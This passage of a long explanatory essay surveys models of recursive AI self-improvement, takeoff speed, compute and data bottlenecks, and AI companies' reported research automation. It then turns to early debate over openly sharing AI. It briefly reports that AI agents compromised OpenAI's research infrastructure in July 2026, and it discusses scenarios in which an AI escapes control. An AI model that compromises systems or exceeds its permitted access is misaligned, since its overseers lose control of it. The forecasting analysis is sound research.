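Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that $r$ is above 1 at about 60%. The value of 1.2 depends heavily on individual steps. For instance, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between estimates of a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The same sequence ends at about 0.6 without that doubling, or at about 2.1 without the adjustment for hardware scale.

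Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for a fixed supply of chips when they arrived at the 1.2 in the table, so it isn't comparable to the 1.2 at the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range, which makes no such allowance. Under one common assumption about how far labour can replace computing power, Ho and Whitfill would have to divide all their values by three to account for fixed chips, which would put all of them below 1.

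If one accepts the adjustments, it is somewhat more likely than not that progress would accelerate. Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of old data will add little. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring what they invent.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, but $r$ alone doesn't determine how quickly. Chan and colleagues calculated the rate of acceleration by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

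For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality has to double $\log_2(10)/0.39$ times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so the nine doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

At that point software is about 500 times as good as at the start, and five weeks bring as much progress as a year does today.

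The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day and that neither chips nor data limit progress. It also assumes that the returns stay the same through all nine doublings, although they must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits. The first doubling is assumed to happen at today's pace, as if automating the research made no immediate difference.

The value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, whereas $\lambda$ is usually included to account for researchers getting in each other's way. Ord gives 1 as its upper limit. The exact value matters because the acceleration depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as well as on their ratio. If $r$ stays the same but $\lambda$ is 0.6, the median value that Davidson and Houlden use, each doubling takes 89% as long as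 the last, and reaching a tenfold pace takes about 37 months instead of 17.

The assumption about the starting pace works in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. A sudden rise from a few thousand researchers to the equivalent of 20 million should have some immediate effect, but the equation can't predict how much. If 2,000 researchers become 20 million, it multiplies the pace by $10{,}000^{1.4}$, or about 400,000. That is implausible because many experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to come one after another. Ho and Whitfill make this objection to the model in general, because economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year.

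Davidson and Houlden therefore estimated the initial jump separately. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers in an earlier survey had guessed that such AI would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Combining these guesses with other estimates, Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times for software progress, with a median of 8. If Chan and colleagues' calculation began at eight times today's pace, it would give about two months instead of 17.

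In Davidson and Houlden's own median case, however, most of the speed-up comes from the jump. The next doubling after it takes about 97% as long as the last, so acceleration is barely noticeable. They also let $r$ fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. Starting from 1.2, $r$ drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then slows. Progress in this case is much faster than today's for a while, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

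The two calculations produce high speeds for different reasons. If the speed comes mainly from a jump, a rival that automates its research six months later gets the same jump, and the leader's advantage is largely what it gained during those six months. If the speed comes from acceleration, the leader's advantage keeps growing after the rival automates.

### The time each pass takes

If $r$ stays above 1 permanently, the growth equation predicts that software quality will become infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects a real system to reach that point, but Ord shows that software quality would usually stop following the equation for a reason unrelated to the limits of intelligence.

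The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice an AI has to invent something, test it and perhaps train a new model before the improvement can contribute to further research. Ord calls the time for one such pass the *generation time*. Let $T_n$ be the length of pass $n$ and $A_n$ the AI's ability after it. Ord's theorem says that ability reaches infinity in a finite time only if both of these hold:

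- The total $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ is finite, even though it has infinitely many terms.
- $A_n$ eventually exceeds every finite level.

If the total time for all passes is infinite, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the total time is finite, infinitely many passes fit, and together they take ability past any level. Bigger gains on each pass can't make up for passes that shorten too slowly. For example, passes of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on take infinite time in total, so there is no singularity however much each pass achieves.

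Ord illustrates a singularity with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers design faster computers and also run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

By the end of the fourth year, speed is infinite. Now suppose that no new generation of computers can take less than three months. The doublings finish at months 24, 36, 42, 45 and 48, and then every three months. After four years, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed grows 16-fold each year. This growth is extremely fast, but it is exponential and has no singularity.

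A minimum generation time also slows progress long before the growth approaches infinity. Chan and colleagues give about three months as the shortest time for a frontier training run today. If improved software joins the research only that often, their other figures imply that software is about 5 times as good after a year as at the start, compared with 13 times in the continuous calculation. It takes 27 months instead of 17 to become 500 times as good. The returns are the same in both calculations, so the whole delay comes from waiting for each new generation.

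Growth can be faster than exponential even when every pass of AI improving AI takes the same time, because the proportional gain per pass may increase. Suppose ability starts at 2 and each three-month pass squares it. It is 4 after three months, 16 after six, 256 after nine and 65,536 after a year. Ability remains finite at every point, but a leader two passes ahead of its rival would have 65,536 against 16 after that year, and the ratio would be even larger three months later.

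Ord finds it more plausible that each pass would multiply ability by roughly the same factor once passes stop getting shorter. Growth in an explosion would then accelerate while machines replace people and passes get shorter, hold at a high but constant percentage rate once passes reach their minimum length, and level off as the software approaches a ceiling. During the constant-rate phase, a six-month lead would mean having only 4 times a rival's ability if ability doubles with each three-month pass, but 100 times if it grows tenfold.

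A few months of accelerating growth would therefore reveal little about how far it will go. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months is faster than exponential, but it never produces a singularity if the pattern continues. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against taking too much comfort from the theorem, because research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

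### AI 2027 and the models that followed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters listed a series of milestones, beginning with a "superhuman coder" and then a "superhuman AI researcher". They estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, and then how much AI at each level would shorten that time. They relied on this method more than on estimates of $r$.

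In a comment on the AI newsletter Interconnects, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that unassisted people would need perhaps five years to get from superhuman coders to superhuman AI researchers. The AI 2027 forecasters estimated that superhuman coders would make software research about five times as fast. At that speed, five years of work would take one year, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. In the forecasters' model, once AI does all the research, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 70% as long as the one before, close to the 76% that Chan and colleagues calculated.

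In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced this approach. It puts more emphasis on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once AI can write code very cheaply, the chips for running experiments become scarce, and further improvements in coding help less and less. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In this model, AI can accelerate its own progress through taste alone if its taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

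In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 model. A simulation can still reach superintelligence without shortening doublings, because the supply of chips can keep growing in the model.

The AI Futures Project also found mistakes in its AI 2027 model of when superhuman coders would arrive. The model had implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find, and it had overestimated how much weaker AIs would speed up research, partly because of a bug. Correcting them delayed the predicted arrival by about two years. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train a new AI model before its improvements take effect. This made very fast takeoffs less likely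 in its forecasts, as one would expect from Ord's argument about generation times.

Forecasters came to expect a slower takeoff that would start sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They were responding to an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of such a researcher before 2029.

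In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

Other critics doubt the measurements behind the forecasts. The December 2025 model used METR's "time horizon" to estimate when coding would be automated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would suggest.

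The AI Futures Project had already accepted part of this criticism, writing in August that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does. Its forecasters now give the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they found that these estimates gave similar dates to methods based on time horizons and company revenue. But the speed-up estimates rest partly on surveys of AI companies' employees, who the forecasters think probably overstate the benefit. The three methods are also less independent than they look, because they all depend on the same forecasters' judgement.

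Forecasts also depend on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect it to rise faster than exponentially, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite. In the December model, assuming exponential growth instead delayed Kokotajlo's forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years. Ord points out that an AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but could still lack human creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

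Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, objects more generally to the idea of a rapid explosion. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks it now rarely gets right, but not so intelligent that it transforms whole fields, and he thinks software will face largely the same constraints as today. Greenblatt replies that the argument for an explosion starts from AI that can fully automate research engineering, which he considers at least plausible within a few years. The broad reliability Lambert expects might be enough for that step, but automating the rest of research from there still depends on the disputed five years and on how much the AI coders would shorten them.

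Researchers also disagree about how long an explosion could continue. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last beyond a single factor of ten in algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect several factors of ten, because they think today's methods are still far less efficient than human learning. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ computing operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about $10^{28}$. That suggests room for a ten-thousandfold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. The gap is weaker evidence that AI could find those improvements quickly. They also call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty.

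### How long a takeoff would last

The models start and finish at different points, so their durations aren't directly comparable. If a model has several versions, the table gives the one with a published duration or probability.

| Model | What happens | Time or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation leads to ten times today's pace | 17 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Three or more years of AI progress happen within one year | about 60% |
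| Davidson and Houlden | Ten or more years of AI progress happen within one year | about 20% |
| AI 2027 | A superhuman coder leads to superintelligence in every field | 13 months |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | An Automated Coder leads to superintelligence within one year | 26% |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | The same, within three years | 43% |

The last two rows use the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. Lifland's own estimates were somewhat higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. If the takeoff also ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take about a year and a half.

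These central results are all much longer than the hours or days in Bostrom's fast class. A takeoff of about a year is possible under all of them, but the AI Futures Model put the probability of a takeoff longer than three years at more than 50%. A rival six months behind would therefore usually begin its own takeoff before the leader had finished.

Even so, the advantage from a six-month lead could vary widely. Davidson and Houlden estimate that *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead has about 3 times as much effective compute as its rival. The ratio would be about 32 if three years of progress happened evenly over one year, and about 100,000 if ten years of progress did.

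## What could slow the feedback loop, and what has been observed

Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months to reach a tenfold pace assumes that AI does all the research and that chips and data never run short. In practice, a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train models, and time for the training to finish. A single step that only people can do might also hold up all the others. Any of these limits could slow a hard takeoff into a soft one.

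### Chips for experiments

AI research needs thinking, and it needs computing power to run experiments. If AI multiplied the thinking while the stock of chips stayed the same, the speedup in research would depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers who are short of chips can largely make up for it by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is below 1, extra researchers mostly wait for the same chips.

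For example, suppose that labour $L$ and chips $K$ have equal weight, and that a laboratory starts with one unit of each. Its effective research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

(At $\sigma = 1$ the formula breaks down, and its limiting value is $\sqrt{KL}$.) If chips stay at one unit, research effort rises by these factors:

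| $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many automated researchers the laboratory runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means when only software improves. If $\sigma$ is above 1, progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1, which is the usual condition. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ must exceed a higher threshold, which is 3 if labour has only a third of the weight. If $\sigma$ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

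To estimate $\sigma$, they looked at what AI companies did as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. That makes $\sigma$ 2.58, so labour and computing power are good substitutes.

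Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an input, because researchers may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, which have grown enormously. Their frontier-experiments model counts how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, which depends on its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its largest models. With this change, the estimate of $\sigma$ drops to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

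The two models give different results because calculations have become cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. Suppose each calculation costs a tenth as much as before, the largest AI models need a hundred times as many calculations, and wages double. Calculations are then much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies buy far more of them per employee, as they would if computing could substitute for researchers. But a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before, and companies that keep paying for such experiments probably can't replace them with more researchers.

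Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the correct measure. This favours the frontier-experiments model, but the data for that model are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. A different method gave a $\sigma$ of 0.89, which would make labour and chips complements.

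The question is still open, and much depends on whether small experiments reveal what works at the frontier. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research could improve the method. But some inventions are hard to assess this way. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find excellent algorithms that they don't have enough chips to use. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales precisely because the supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, they would have had reason to look for others.

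### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and from demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress. Human experts may also have little to demonstrate to a system that outperforms them.

In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting a model make many attempts and training it on whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change training code, run it and see whether the result improved. It suits biology less well, because checking an answer may take a slow or expensive experiment.

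A shortage of data might therefore limit what the feedback loop produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so they could accelerate without the broad ones. A company might then have a system that is far better than any human at optimizing software but only modestly better than last year's system at running a factory.

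Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, a test called WeirdML that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

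### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, the project goes ten times faster. Better AI can't raise that figure until it takes over some of the remaining 10%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, concludes that the speed-up in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

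The same thing can happen inside an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues imagine software with two necessary parts that each use half the computing power. If AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total computing power needed. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room to improve. A low-level program that already uses chips at 50% of their potential can become at most twice as efficient.

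*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about partial automation. In its model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This would be a soft takeoff by duration, although growth of this kind is fastest at the end.

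The basic model behind *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary in World Commerce Review, assumes there are no bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. With such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less and less, and growth tails off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The researchers believe these bottlenecks are real and important, but that fast automation could overcome them. Even then, according to the summary, an economy only just past the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to show it. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

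### Too many researchers at once

A company that suddenly had 20 million automated researchers would need to find useful work for all of them. If two teams wrote the same paper, the second would add nothing new. The standard growth equation allows for some duplication, but it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce becomes.

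Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run much shorter. Researchers also need time to learn from one another's results.

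Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology* to the growth equation. This is anything that helps people or machines divide up research and recombine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard predictions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion may still happen, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

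Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. This could produce a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one system tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

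To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. A second round with better coordination tools would show how far those tools can move that point.

### Waiting, and choosing to wait

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Developers may be able to work around this limit by training an existing model further instead of starting a new one, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

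Companies can also slow the loop deliberately. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A rule that covers one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.

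Public opposition slows the supply of chips more than it slows software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures on how far AI has taken over their own research.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
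|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

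OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI is already better than people at some well-defined research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must speed up the training code for a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents the open safety problem of how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between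 the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

AI is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

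Debugging is another weak point. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. OpenAI's agents also still need a lot of steering. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

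### How long a task AI can finish

METR, which is outside the AI companies, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. This time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The horizons for 80% reliability are much shorter.

Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months. If it kept doubling at that rate from 16 hours in April 2026, it would reach about 1,700 hours by July 2028. That is ten months of full-time work, and many whole research projects take no longer.

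METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because the model was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an update in January 2026 raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With so few long tasks, a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. The estimates might therefore be least precise if AI began to improve much faster, which is when they would matter most.

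### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even if coding really were eight times as fast, research would speed up by less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project is 30% coding, 40% waiting for experiments, and 30% deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Making the coding eight times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast. People also have to check the new code, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

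In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded that a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and people's poor record at judging their own speed-up.

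There is also dispute over how much a gain in staff output speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate. Its author guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, so a true fourfold gain would already come close to doubling it.

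In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR's later estimate of about twice the historical rate is compatible with this because METR did not attribute the whole increase to AI.

Progress at twice the old rate can still be steady. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI's contribution would keep speeding it up even if the number of staff and chips stopped growing. They trace the loop in three steps:

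1. *More research effort improves algorithms.* Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so one doubling of effort goes with about one doubling of efficiency.
2. *Better algorithms make AI more capable.* Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.
3. *More capable AI adds research effort.* Nobody has measured this directly.

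The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point, compounded continuously.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 15% a point, research effort would have had to grow about twelvefold between the two models for progress to sustain itself. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that range, their productivity rose only about 9% a point. So AI progress was probably not self-sustaining over this period, even on a generous estimate of how much AI helped.

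The margin isn't large, though. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still grew only threefold, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

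The 9% is also an average, and the latest points probably add more than the early ones did. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Signs that a hard takeoff has begun

A sudden rise in test scores would not be enough to show that the feedback loop had started. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI did little AI research.

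A further problem is that one model can strongly affect estimates of acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own estimates of how much the index's growth had sped up. Growth was 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends heavily on Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that this model might be the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain.

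Better evidence would come from inside the companies, and would have to separate the effects of AI from those of more chips and staff. These changes together would be strong evidence of a hard takeoff:

- Algorithmic efficiency takes less time to double with each new generation, even after allowing for growth in chips and staff.
- Each additional point of capability adds more than about 15% to research effort.
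- The time from one improved model to the next keeps falling.
- Agents need fewer interventions from people, including on the choice of what to research.
- AI also improves faster at work where answers are slow or difficult to check. Without this, the acceleration might stay confined to programming and mathematics.

Companies could report most of this information. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends running AI systems for research, one of the figures the threshold depends on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, and how researchers divide their time.

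Even with perfect data, confirmation that progress was accelerating would come late. If each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. An observer who waited for all three would have confirmation after ten and a half months, less than seven months before the pace reached ten times today's.

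## Augmenting people with AI tools

An improvement in AI also makes its users more capable. If everyone could direct systems nearly as good as the best one, rapid progress in AI would make them all more capable at once, and nobody would need to fall far behind. AI tools can also reach people much faster than brain implants or genetic modifications. Several AI companies have therefore presented wide access as a safeguard against one actor dominating the rest.

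### OpenAI's founding argument and the reply to it

In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for an AI laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought was the safest version of the future. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to emails reproduced by The Decoder. That December, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) gave the slightly more cautious wording "as is possible safely".

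The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman whether putting AI in many hands would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, so many people with AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor. But if Dr. Evil got hold of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it. According to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), Musk and Altman had decided over dinner that many competing systems would be better than a few controlled by big corporations.

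This argument assumes that defenders can respond about as quickly as attackers can act. That may be true in computer security, where AI speeds up both sides, but biology looks harder. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Millions of well-meaning people with excellent AI might still respond too late to one attacker.

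In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a reply published on Slate Star Codex within a week of the announcement, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan makes most sense if AI rises slowly from below human level to above it. Many roughly equal systems would then exist, people would have time to correct their faults, and the main worry would be who controls them. But he argued that if an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February, giving everyone a copy achieves little, because soon after the first useful AI appears "nobody 'has' the AIs at all".

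Alexander also thought that openness could do harm. In his example, Dr. Good is willing to spend years testing an AI before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral is not. If Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can run it at once, so the most careless person in the world decides how much testing it gets first. A hard takeoff makes this worse because tests on a system as intelligent as a cow reveal little about the superhuman one that follows a month later.

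He doubted that sharing was necessary even in a slow takeoff. A government would probably intervene if it noticed a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself, and the company could avoid this only by overtaking the government before it could react. This is the less convincing half of the reply, because it depends on governments acting in time and mostly leaves out the possibility that a government wants the advantage for itself.

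In an email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person who had enough hardware to build an unsafe AI that then takes off. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the results, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". People could then use OpenAI's AI but would not have the means to make it, which is much less than Altman had described to Levy.

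Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by stressing how much computing power the first human-level AI would require. If Hibbard is right, a careless individual can't download the design and run it, but neither can most other people, so publishing the design does less to spread power.

### Later versions

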